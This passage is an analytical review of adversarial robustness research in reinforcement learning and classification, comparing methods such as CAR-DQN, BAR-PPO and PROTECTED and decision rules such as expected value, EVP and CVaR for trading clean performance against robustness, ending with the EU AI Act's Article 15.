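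When states form a continuous range, the assumption that a shift of ε never changes the best action can hold everywhere only if one action is always best. A chain of such shifts can lead from any state to any other, and no shift in the chain would change the best action. On a road, the same steering command would then be best everywhere.

Li and colleagues tested on video games, where the assumption is more plausible. Their attacker could change each pixel by one brightness step out of 255, which is unlikely to turn one frame into another that needs a different action.

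Exceptions may also do little harm in continuous tasks, because the two best actions are almost equally good near the point where the agent should switch between them. If a shift within the budget changes the value of any action by at most c, the action that is best in the false state is at most 2c worse than the best action in the true state. The total loss over an episode is then at most 2c/(1 − γ). The conflict is therefore severe only where a small change in the agent's observation can hide a large change in the value of its actions, as in the valve task, where confusing the two states lowers the reward by 6 in a single step.

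If ordinary training aims for the same policy, it is puzzling that its results are so fragile. Li and colleagues attribute this to how training measures error. An ordinary Q-network learns to estimate Q* by reducing its average error. Its estimates can be nearly perfect on average but badly wrong in tiny regions close to every state, where an attacker can push the observation. Li and colleagues' method, CAR-DQN, instead approximately reduces the largest error within the budget. This table compares the two kinds of training on four games, with the lower score from two attacks:

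| Game | Average error: clean | Average error: attacked | Largest error: clean | Largest error: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 33.9 | 0.0 | 33.3 | 33.2 |
| BankHeist | 1,326 | 0 | 1,356 | 1,356 |
| RoadRunner | 43,795 | 0 | 49,500 | 48,050 |

Clean performance fell only on Freeway, by about 2%. The clean gain on RoadRunner is less certain, because the two scores have standard errors of 1,066 and 2,106. These results fit the theory, but the attack budget was tiny, and both attacks were designed only to make the agent choose an action other than its preferred one. The older defence RADIAL scored 1,342 on BankHeist both with and without an attack, so some of these games may involve little conflict between clean performance and robustness.

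### Poor stopping points in training

The losses were much larger on the simulated robots, where worst-case training reduced clean return by 32 to 72%. Li and colleagues reported these results in their 2025 study of policy optimization, which has the same lead author as the work on video games. They argue that the training process causes the losses, because standard and worst-case training have the same best policy in theory.

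That theory uses a decision process that also appears in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025). This process limits the attacker to perturbations that leave the best action unchanged. The attackers in the robot experiments had fixed numerical budgets instead, so their perturbations may have changed the best action.

Gradient training makes small changes to a policy that raise its return, and stops when no small change helps. The policy it stops at may be far worse than the best one. In worst-case training, the adversary hardly affects the returns of robust policies but sharply lowers those of fragile ones. If the way from a mediocre robust policy to a good one leads through fragile policies, training gets stuck at the mediocre one because the policies in between now have lower returns. In one task with two states and two actions,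 training stopped at a poor policy from about a third of the starting policies.

Li and colleagues' remedy, BARPO, uses a milder adversary. Like the MAD attack, this adversary tries to change the policy's actions as much as possible, even if another false observation would cost more reward. The version called BAR-PPO also includes the clean return in the training objective. These are its results, with standard deviations over 50 episodes:

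| Robot | Standard training, clean | BAR-PPO, clean | BAR-PPO, lowest under attack | Best other defence, lowest under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3081 ± 638 | 3684 ± 20 | 1340 ± 42 | 1286 ± 282 |
| Walker2d | 4662 ± 22 | 4732 ± 86 | 2699 ± 1192 | 1064 ± 999 |
| HalfCheetah | 5048 ± 526 | 4837 ± 99 | 3181 ± 1593 | 2270 ± 1318 |
| Ant | 5381 ± 1308 | 5024 ± 117 | 2825 ± 757 | 2364 ± 47 |

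BAR-PPO recovered most of the clean return that worst-case training had lost, and it did better under attack. But it trailed standard training by 4% on HalfCheetah and 7% on Ant, and its lead under attack on Hopper is too small to be reliable. The spreads describe only one agent per method, the median of 17, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs.

BAR-PPO wins on Ant only because one of the six attacks, a learned adversary, reduced SA-PPO's return to 2355. SA-PPO, an older defence that trains for stable actions, had a higher clean return (5367) than BAR-PPO and did better under the other five attacks.

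Further tests suggest that the strongest adversary causes only part of the clean loss. When Li and colleagues kept that adversary but added the clean return to the objective, the clean return on HalfCheetah rose from 1412 to 4997. Much of the original loss may therefore have occurred because the objective didn't reward clean performance. The milder adversary mattered more under attack, where BAR-PPO's lowest return was almost three times as high.

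Some trade-off remained even with the milder adversary. On Walker2d, adding the clean return to the objective raised clean performance from about 4,270 to 4,732 but lowered the worst return under attack from about 3,470 to 2,699.

If the theory applied exactly to these robots, the best policy would lose no return under attack, but BAR-PPO lost 34% to 64% of its clean return. Better training might reduce this loss further, or the budgets may allow some attacks that create real conflicts like the one in the valve task. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

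### Limiting the adversary state by state

An attack with a fixed perturbation budget can do far more harm in some states than in others. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a narrow bridge. In open terrain, an agent can recover from almost any false observation, but on the bridge the same attack can make crossing impossible. If the bridge is the only way to the goal, an agent that trains against such an attack has nothing useful to learn.

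Their solution is to limit the attack in each state so that it leaves part of the reward within reach. Let Q_clean be the best value an agent can achieve without an attack and Q_worst the best it can achieve against the strongest attack. An attack is α-reward-preserving if an agent that adapts to it can still achieve at least

Q_worst + α(Q_clean − Q_worst).

With Q_clean = 10, Q_worst = −10 and α = 0.3, the attack must leave the agent able to achieve a value of at least −4. Setting α to 0 allows the strongest attack, and setting it to 1 allows only attacks that cause no loss.

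The choice of α affects which actions the agent learns to prefer. Suppose one route is worth 10 without an attack and 2 under the strongest attack, while a safer route is worth 8 and 6. The safer route loses 2 in clean value and gains 4 in the worst case. Schott and colleagues show that the preference switches approximately when the worst-case gain exceeds α/(1 − α) times the clean loss. Here the agent would choose the safer route if α were below two thirds.

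If the strongest attack destroys all reward everywhere, no route is safer than another. The best clean policy is therefore still the best under the limited attack, and training against the limited attack need not change the agent's preferred route. The agent can still learn to recover from false observations on that route.

They illustrate the method on a small grid with a goal in one corner and several deadly cells. Worst-case planning made the agent too cautious to take the path to the goal, but with α = 0.3 the agent reached it. For neural networks, they train a second network to estimate the return at each attack strength, and use its estimates to set the strength in each state. They report that intermediate values of α produced policies that withstood a wide range of attack strengths without losing clean performance. These policies outperformed ones trained with a fixed or randomly chosen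 strength.

However, the limit applies only during training. In the valve task, the best guaranteed return is 1 without an attack and 0.4 under the strongest one, so α = 0.5 requires the attacker to leave the agent able to earn at least 0.7. An attacker that replaces the observation with a coin flip can therefore do so in at most 10% of episodes, and the agent's best response is to keep opening the valve that fits the observation. A real attacker that ignored the limit and always swapped the two states would reduce this policy's return to −5.

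The method also needs estimates of the clean and worst-case values, which the agent doesn't know at the start. The intermediate values in the formula generally don't correspond to any decision process an attacker could create, so the guarantees for the practical algorithm are weaker than the definition suggests.

### Keeping several policies

An operator doesn't have to commit to one point on the frontier if the system can switch policies. A valve controller that knew when attacks were happening could earn 1 in quiet periods and 0.4 during attacks. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, propose a method called PROTECTED that learns when to switch from the returns it observes. (They are a different team from the Liu and colleagues who measured safety costs.)

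Training builds a small set of policies. A policy is dominated if some mixture of the policies already in the set does at least as well against every attacker, so adding it would bring no benefit. The training program looks for policies that are not dominated:

1. It starts with one policy.
2. It trains a new policy and an attacker together, so that the new policy beats the existing ones by as much as possible against that attacker.
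3. It adds the new policy to the set and repeats.

In use, the system picks one policy at random at the start of each episode. It then observes the return and gives more weight to policies that have done well. The aim is a low regret, which here means the gap between the returns collected and those of the best single policy against the same attackers. For K policies, T episodes and H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the average regret per episode relative to the best policy in the set is at most

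2H · √(K ln K / T).

With 5 policies, 1,000 steps and 800 episodes, the gap is guaranteed to be at most about 200 out of a possible 1,000. Lowering this bound to 20 would take 80,000 episodes.

Adaptation was faster in the experiments, where the system reliably found the best policy within 800 episodes. This table compares a set of five policies with WocaR, the strongest of the three other defences under attack. The lowest return is the worst average over four kinds of attack, and the spreads are standard deviations over 50 episodes:

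| Robot | PROTECTED, clean | WocaR, clean | PROTECTED, lowest under attack | WocaR, lowest under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3652 ± 108 | 3616 ± 99 | 2526 ± 682 | 2390 ± 145 |
| Walker2d | 6319 ± 31 | 4156 ± 495 | 5803 ± 857 | 2722 ± 173 |
| HalfCheetah | 7095 ± 88 | 6032 ± 68 | 4411 ± 718 | 4269 ± 172 |
| Ant | 5769 ± 290 | 5596 ± 225 | 4312 ± 281 | 3164 ± 163 |

PROTECTED's gains under attack are large on Walker2d and Ant but within sampling error on Hopper and HalfCheetah. It also had the highest clean return on every robot, but the comparison includes no undefended policy, so it doesn't show how much the method lowers clean performance. WocaR's lowest return on Walker2d was 2722 in this study and 1064 in the BARPO study, with the same nominal budget, so comparing figures across the two studies can't show whether PROTECTED or BAR-PPO is better.

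PROTECTED is best suited to attackers that stay for many episodes. It also collected more reward on Ant than the other defences when Liu and colleagues tested attackers that switched on and off. But an attacker that strikes once can do its damage before the weights change, and that may be enough to wreck a real robot.

Three policies were enough to beat the other defences under the strongest attack, although training took about twice as long. Some tasks would need far more policies. Liu and colleagues construct a task with only two states, two actions and H steps, in which a set of fewer than 2^H policies falls short of the best return by at least 0.25 against some attacker. For 20 steps, 2^H is more than a million. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can always keep regret low relative to every possible policy. Their proof relies on an attacker that can swap two states with very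 different rewards and consequences, as in the valve task, and they suggest that the result may not hold when states that look alike also behave alike.

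## Choosing between robustness and clean performance

An operator comparing two policies often finds that one performs better without attacks and the other under attack. The better choice depends on how often attacks occur and how much harm they do.

### The expected-value rule

Suppose attackers interfere in a share p of episodes. A policy with clean return N and return under attack W then collects, on average,

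(1 − p)N + pW.

Let ΔN be the clean return that the operator gives up by choosing the more robust policy, and ΔW the return that this policy gains under attack. The average return changes by pΔW − (1 − p)ΔN, so the robust policy is better when

p > ΔN / (ΔN + ΔW).

In the valve task, shutting the pump down lowers the clean return by 0.6 and raises the return under attack by 5.4, so it is the better policy if attackers interfere in more than 10% of episodes. This threshold depends only on differences between returns, so adding a constant to every return doesn't change it, though it would change relative degradation.

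The rule gives the following thresholds for the simulated robots that Li and colleagues trained in their 2025 study, which reports the returns but not the thresholds. The last column replaces worst-case training with BAR-PPO, which trains against a milder adversary.

| Robot | ΔN, worst-case training | ΔW, worst-case training | Threshold, worst-case training | Threshold, BAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
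| Hopper | 980 | 922 | 52% | better in both conditions |
| Walker2d | 2567 | 934 | 73% | better in both conditions |
| HalfCheetah | 3636 | 1292 | 74% | 6% |
| Ant | 3672 | 4755 | 44% | 6% |

Few robots are likely to face an attack in half of their episodes, so worst-case training is hard to justify on these figures. BAR-PPO is worthwhile even when attacks are much rarer, and on two robots it is worthwhile even without attacks.

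The thresholds are approximate because returns varied widely between episodes. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 45% to 57% for the Hopper threshold, and zero to about 11% for the BAR-PPO threshold on Ant. Differences between training runs would widen these ranges.

W is also the lowest return under any of the six attacks the team tried, so the thresholds apply to a capable attacker. If attackers used only the maximal action difference (MAD) attack, the HalfCheetah threshold would rise from 74% to 88%. On Walker2d, the standard policy would be better even if attackers interfered in every episode, because it collected a return of 4507 under MAD and the worst-case-trained policy collected 1944. An attack stronger than all six could move a threshold in either direction, depending on which policy lost more.

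### The cost of catastrophic failures

A return may leave out the worst consequence of an attack, such as a wrecked robot. Let K be the cost of one catastrophic failure, in the same units as the return. Let Δf be how much more often the standard policy fails catastrophically under attack than the robust one. If neither policy fails this way without an attack, the threshold becomes

ΔN / (ΔN + ΔW + KΔf).

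Li and colleagues don't report catastrophic failures, so the next table assumes that the standard policy fails in 50% of attacked episodes and the worst-case-trained policy in 10%, which makes Δf 0.4.

| Robot | K = 0 | K = 10,000 | K = 100,000 | K = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 52% | 17% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Walker2d | 73% | 34% | 5.9% | 0.6% |
| HalfCheetah | 74% | 41% | 8.1% | 0.9% |
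| Ant | 44% | 30% | 7.6% | 0.9% |

A loss of 100,000 is roughly the reward the standard HalfCheetah policy earns in 20 clean episodes. If an attack can destroy a robot worth that much, even worst-case training is worthwhile when attackers interfere in one episode in ten. When K is large, the threshold is almost inversely proportional to it, so an operator who misjudges the loss from a failure by a factor of ten will misjudge the threshold by nearly as much.

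The robust policy isn't always the better choice when failures are severe, because it may also fail more often when nobody attacks. If it fails catastrophically in an extra 1% of unattacked episodes, the threshold can't fall below 0.01/(0.01 + 0.4), or about 2.4%, however large K is.

### Attackers who respond to weakness

The main objection to the rule is that it treats p as fixed, like the chance of rain, when attackers are more likely to target a system that breaks easily. An operator who sees no attacks on a robust system might conclude that it doesn't need to be robust, even though its robustness may be why attackers leave it alone.

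Game theorists describe this situation as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a choice and the other observes it before responding. The operator should predict the response to each policy and pick the policy with the best result. Suppose an attacker on HalfCheetah gains one point for every point of return destroyed, and each attack costs the attacker 1,000 points:

| Policy | Damage from an attack | Attacker's choice | Resulting return |
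|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5261 | attack | −213 |
| Worst-case training | 333 | don't attack | 1412 |
| BAR-PPO | 1656 | attack | 3181 |

Worst-case training deters the attacker completely, but BAR-PPO is still the better choice because it collects more under attack than the worst-case-trained policy does without one. If an attacker had to give up 6,000 points for each attack, nobody would attack any of the three policies, and the standard policy would be best. The share of attacked episodes now depends on which policy the operator chooses. To predict it, the operator has to estimate what the attacker gains from an attack and gives up to launch it, which may be harder than estimating p from past attacks.

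Solving such a game approximately can also make things worse. *Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty* (Norris, Lee and colleagues, 2026) simulates the placement of 20 military assets at bases in the Indo-Pacific region. If the adversary observes the placement, it shifts towards attacks on the occupied bases. The robust planner chooses a placement, calculates the adversary's response and plans again, for up to ten rounds. The ordinary planner uses the original threat estimate and doesn't account for a response.

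The robust planner did well when the original estimate was misleading. That estimate put the chance of an attack on the most valuable base at only 5%, so the ordinary planner placed everything there. As the adversary's chance of observing the placement rose from 0 to 1, the ordinary plan's efficiency score fell from 0.062 to 0.022, while the robust plan still scored 0.058.

With two of the three other threat estimates, the robust plan did much worse than the ordinary one against an adversary that always observed the placement. It scored 0.027 and 0.026, while the ordinary plan scored 0.065 in both cases. Norris and colleagues describe these losses as small, but both are larger than the gain of 0.035 in the favourable case. They explain that the repeated planning can cycle without settling on a good placement. The adversary may also be poorly modelled. In one of these two cases, the ordinary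 plan's score rose from 0.059 to 0.065 as the adversary observed more, which wouldn't happen if the adversary used the information well.

### Expected Viable Performance

A system can have a better average than another and still be useless in practice. McCoppin and colleagues give the example of a program that saves labour by reading handwriting to sort mail. If it misreads more than 5% of the mail, correcting the mistakes costs more than the program saves. Whether it misreads 20% or 40% hardly matters, because the business wouldn't use it in either case.

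Their metric, Expected Viable Performance (EVP), therefore gives no credit for performance below a minimum useful level τ. Let a(δ) be a model's accuracy under attacks of size δ, and D the size at which accuracy first falls below τ. Then

EVP = ∫ a(δ) dδ, from δ = 0 to D.

This is the area under the accuracy curve up to the point where the model stops being useful. To estimate it, the tester measures accuracy at a series of attack sizes and adds up the areas under the curve between them.

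For example, suppose model A has 98% clean accuracy and loses 40 percentage points for each unit of attack size, while model B starts at 90% and loses 10. With a minimum accuracy of 85%, A remains useful up to an attack size of 0.325 and has an EVP of 0.30, while B remains useful up to 0.5 and has an EVP of 0.44. With a minimum of 95%, A's EVP falls to 0.07 and B's is zero, because B's clean accuracy is already below the minimum.

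McCoppin and colleagues found the same kind of reversal among models trained on CIFAR-10. The ordinary model had the highest EVP when the minimum accuracy was above about 95%. A model trained against small perturbations was best between 85% and 95%, and models trained against larger ones were best at lower minimums. Adversarial training can therefore be too strong for a given use if it gives up accuracy above the minimum to gain accuracy below it.

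The standard version of EVP treats all attack sizes as equally likely, so clean performance has almost no weight. That is a poor assumption for a system that attackers rarely target. The more general formula behind EVP lets the tester give each size its own probability. If a share 1 − p of inputs is clean and the rest have attacks of one size, this formula becomes the expected-value rule, except that any performance below the minimum counts as zero.

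The sharp cut-off can exaggerate small differences, since a model with 85.1% accuracy gets full credit and one with 84.9% gets none. McCoppin and colleagues plan to develop softer thresholds. They also suggest default minimum accuracies for testers who have no particular use in mind, but these are very low. The default for ten classes is 25%, which would not be nearly enough for sorting mail.

The same idea applies to returns. If a HalfCheetah robot had to collect at least 1,500 points to be worth running, the worst-case-trained policy would be unsuitable at any p, because it collects only 1,412 without an attack.

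### Conditional value at risk

An operator may care more about bad episodes than the average but not want to plan only for the single worst one. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean of the worst outcomes. For a chosen share q of episodes,

CVaR_q = E[G | G ≤ v_q],

where G is the return and v_q is the level that the lowest share q of returns doesn't exceed. CVaR10 is the mean of the worst 10%.

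Suppose a policy earns a return of 100 in 95 of 100 episodes and −100 in the five that attackers disrupt. Its mean return is 90 and its worst is −100. Its CVaR10, the average return over the worst ten episodes, is 0 because those ten include the five disrupted episodes and five normal ones.

In this example, attacked episodes make up 5% of all episodes but half of the worst tenth. Attacks therefore have ten times as much weight in CVaR10 as in the average return, and the threshold for choosing a robust policy falls by the same factor. For worst-case training on HalfCheetah, it falls from 74% to 7.4%. This calculation assumes that returns don't vary among clean episodes or among attacked ones. If some clean episodes also go badly, they take up part of the worst tenth and the effect is smaller.

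Harikumar, Katt and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty*, used CVaR10 to test a method for deciding which data to collect. A doctor, for example, has to choose a treatment for a new patient and can first look up how a few earlier patients fared. The usual method looks up the cases that will reveal most about which treatment is best. The new method asks which treatment would have the best result if some of the patient's details, such as a cholesterol reading, were wrong by up to ε in the most harmful direction. For each treatment d it calculates

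V_d = the lowest utility of d over all permitted errors,

and it looks up the cases that will reveal most about which treatment has the highest V_d.

The team tested both methods on artificial data with 500 test cases and 5,000 perturbations. The new method had a better mean, worst case and CVaR10 under perturbation, but the usual method chose the best treatment more often without perturbation. The paper plots these results without printing the values, so the size of the trade-off is hard to judge.

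On records of patients with knee arthritis, with body mass index as the uncertain variable, the two methods were about equally accurate without perturbation. With a perturbation budget of 0.7, the new method did at least as well as the others, but with a budget of 20, it did worse than several of them on all three measures. Harikumar and colleagues say this is to be expected, because they proved that a larger budget can never raise the worst-case utility. But that proof applies to every treatment decision, whichever method produces it, so it can't explain why their method did worse than others under the same budget. Their method may have become too pessimistic to collect useful data.

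They calculate CVaR10 over the worst perturbations of each case and then average over cases. The average could therefore hide a group of patients who all fared badly. An operator who worries about such groups should also calculate CVaR across patients.

### Hard limits and the Pareto frontier

All these rules need some estimate of how likely attacks are or how bad their results may be. An operator can avoid estimating p by setting a hard limit on one measure and choosing

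the highest N for which W ≥ w,

where w is the lowest acceptable return under attack. Limits on safety costs work the same way. Li and colleagues' results for Ant show how the choice depends on the limit:

| Policy | Clean return | Lowest return under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5381 | −3107 |
| SA-PPO | 5367 | 2355 |
| BAR-PPO | 5024 | 2825 |
| RADIAL | 4358 | 2364 |
| WocaR | 4069 | 1830 |
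| Worst-case training | 1709 | 1648 |

SA-PPO is the best choice if the minimum is 2,000. Only BAR-PPO meets a minimum of 2,500, and no policy meets a minimum of 3,000.

The first three policies form the Pareto frontier. BAR-PPO beats each of the other three in both conditions, so an operator can discard them without knowing p. The operator can then use the expected-value rule to choose among the remaining policies. The standard policy is best if attackers interfere in fewer than 0.3% of episodes, SA-PPO is best from there to about 42%, and BAR-PPO is best above that. On Ant, an operator with all six policies would never choose worst-case training, so its 44% threshold has no practical use.

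The boundaries between policies are uncertain. The 14-point difference in clean return between the standard policy and SA-PPO is far smaller than the sampling error, and the difference between SA-PPO and BAR-PPO under attack is also within it. But the data clearly show that SA-PPO avoids a huge loss under attack while giving up little or no clean return.

### Reading a published frontier

A frontier can also mislead readers who rely on its description without checking the numbers. Norris and colleagues published one for their military planner, which has a setting from 0 to 0.8 that controls the hostility of the scenarios it prepares for. They measured the remaining readiness in 50 very hostile scenarios and the loss of placement quality, which is how much less valuable the chosen bases are than those chosen at setting 0.

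| Setting | Readiness in hostile scenarios | Loss of placement quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2612 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.2612 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.2596 | about 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.2596 | about 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.2708 | 2.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.3088 | 10.7% |

The paper recommends a middle setting, 0.40, and says it captures most of the gain in robustness. But in its own table, readiness rises by 0.0096 between settings 0 and 0.40, and by 0.0476 between 0 and 0.80. The middle setting therefore captures about 20% of the gain, with about 19% of the loss in clean performance.

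Up to setting 0.40, each percentage point of placement quality given up adds 0.0047 to readiness, and after that it adds 0.0044. The frontier is therefore almost a straight line with no natural stopping point, although the paper describes diminishing returns and an "effectively infinite" exchange rate up to 0.40. A planner who used the 0.80 plan in a random 19% of cases and the setting-0 plan in the rest would lose as much placement quality on average as at 0.40, and would have an average readiness of 0.2703, almost the same as the 0.2708 in the table.

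Settings 0.10 and 0.20 aren't on the frontier, because readiness is slightly lower than at setting 0 and the cost is no lower. The differences are tiny and come from five random seeds, so they may be due to chance. A second experiment by the same team, with ten seeds and two regions, gives even less support for the middle setting, 0.40, which captured 8 to 10% of the gain in the Indo-Pacific region and about 3% in Europe.

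The hostile test scenarios may also favour the highest setting. The same program generated the training and test scenarios, and the test scenarios were set at 0.9, so a planner trained at 0.80 had already seen threats much like those in the test. The paper calls its readiness measure "worst-case", but the formula averages over scenarios, so a plan could fail badly in a few and still score well.

Even with a correct frontier, the planner has to choose a setting. Readiness and placement quality have different units, so the planner has to decide how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

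### Managing the risk without a robust model

Operators may be able to avoid much of this choice by protecting the system around the model. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should do this first. They start from a break-even calculation for a classifier. The standard model has accuracy A, and a robust model has accuracy A − z. They assume that every attack on the standard model succeeds and every attack on the robust one fails. If all errors cost the same, the robust model is better when

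pA > z.

This is the expected-value rule with ΔN = z and ΔW = A − z. If A is 95% and attackers produce 1% of inputs, the robust model is worth choosing only if its clean accuracy is at most 0.95 percentage points lower. This calculation assumes that attacks always succeed against the standard model and never succeed against the robust one. Both assumptions favour the robust model, since real attacks often fail against standard models and often succeed against robust ones. The formula also leaves out training, which can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for a robust model.

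The conclusion changes if errors under attack cost more. Raff and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a bank loan. A customer who receives a loan by mistake may pay it back, or a court may recover the money, but a fraudster will have moved it out of reach. If an error under attack costs r times as much as an ordinary error, the same assumptions give a largest acceptable accuracy loss of

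z = rpA / (1 − p + rp).

With p still at 1%, the acceptable loss is about 8.7 percentage points for r = 10 and 48 points for r = 100. A company that faces costly fraud could therefore accept a much less accurate model if that model stopped the attacks.

Raff and colleagues would rather reduce p. They suggest several ways to do so:

- Users could have to register with a credit card or a cryptographic key before they can query the model.
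- Simple rules written by people could check the model's decisions.
- Regular retraining could make an attack stop working soon after someone has developed it.
- Experts could check a random sample of decisions, which would also limit how large p might be without anyone noticing. If 300 random checks found no attack, p would probably be below 1%.

One case that Raff and colleagues discuss is a tax office in China that used face recognition to approve invoices. Criminals stole people's photographs, animated them to pass the check and obtained $77 million. They point out that requiring people to register in person and sign invoices with a cryptographic key would have been a better defence than a more robust face-recognition model.

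Some of the systems covered earlier support this argument. A tracker can keep a car from running a STOP sign that the car's detector often misses, and Kairos blocked most attacks on a language-model agent without retraining the agent's model.

But Raff and colleagues name several limits to protection around the model. In one of their eight case studies, attackers examined the antivirus product Cylance, found strings that it treated as signs of harmless software and added them to malware. The company couldn't restrict access because it sold the program to home users, so a more robust model was one of the few remedies. Raff and colleagues also recommend robust models for governments, banks and companies whose models other firms build into their own products. As ordinary security improves, attacking the model may become the easiest way into other companies' systems too, so they advise those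 companies to include robustness in their long-term plans.

Otherwise, their risk estimates are mostly judgement. They assign p a value near zero for attackers who know the whole model, because such attackers have usually broken into the company already and have easier ways to do harm. That reasoning fails for a company that uses an openly published model, since anyone can download it and develop attacks. Restricting access also does little for a system that takes its input from the outside world, such as a car that reads road signs.

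### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

For some systems, the operator's choice must also meet legal requirements. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their lifetime. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. The systems must also withstand faults and attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour, including through adversarial examples where relevant.

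The article requires security measures that suit the circumstances and the risks, but it sets no numerical minimum and doesn't specify how much accuracy a provider may give up for robustness. It allows providers to achieve robustness through backup systems and fail-safe plans. A provider can therefore meet part of the requirement with the kind of protection that Raff and colleagues recommend, but would still need evidence that the whole system withstands attacks.

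These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The listed uses include safety components of the electricity supply, so some grid controllers will fall under Article 15. Cars mostly come under separate vehicle-approval rules, and Article 15 doesn't apply to them directly.
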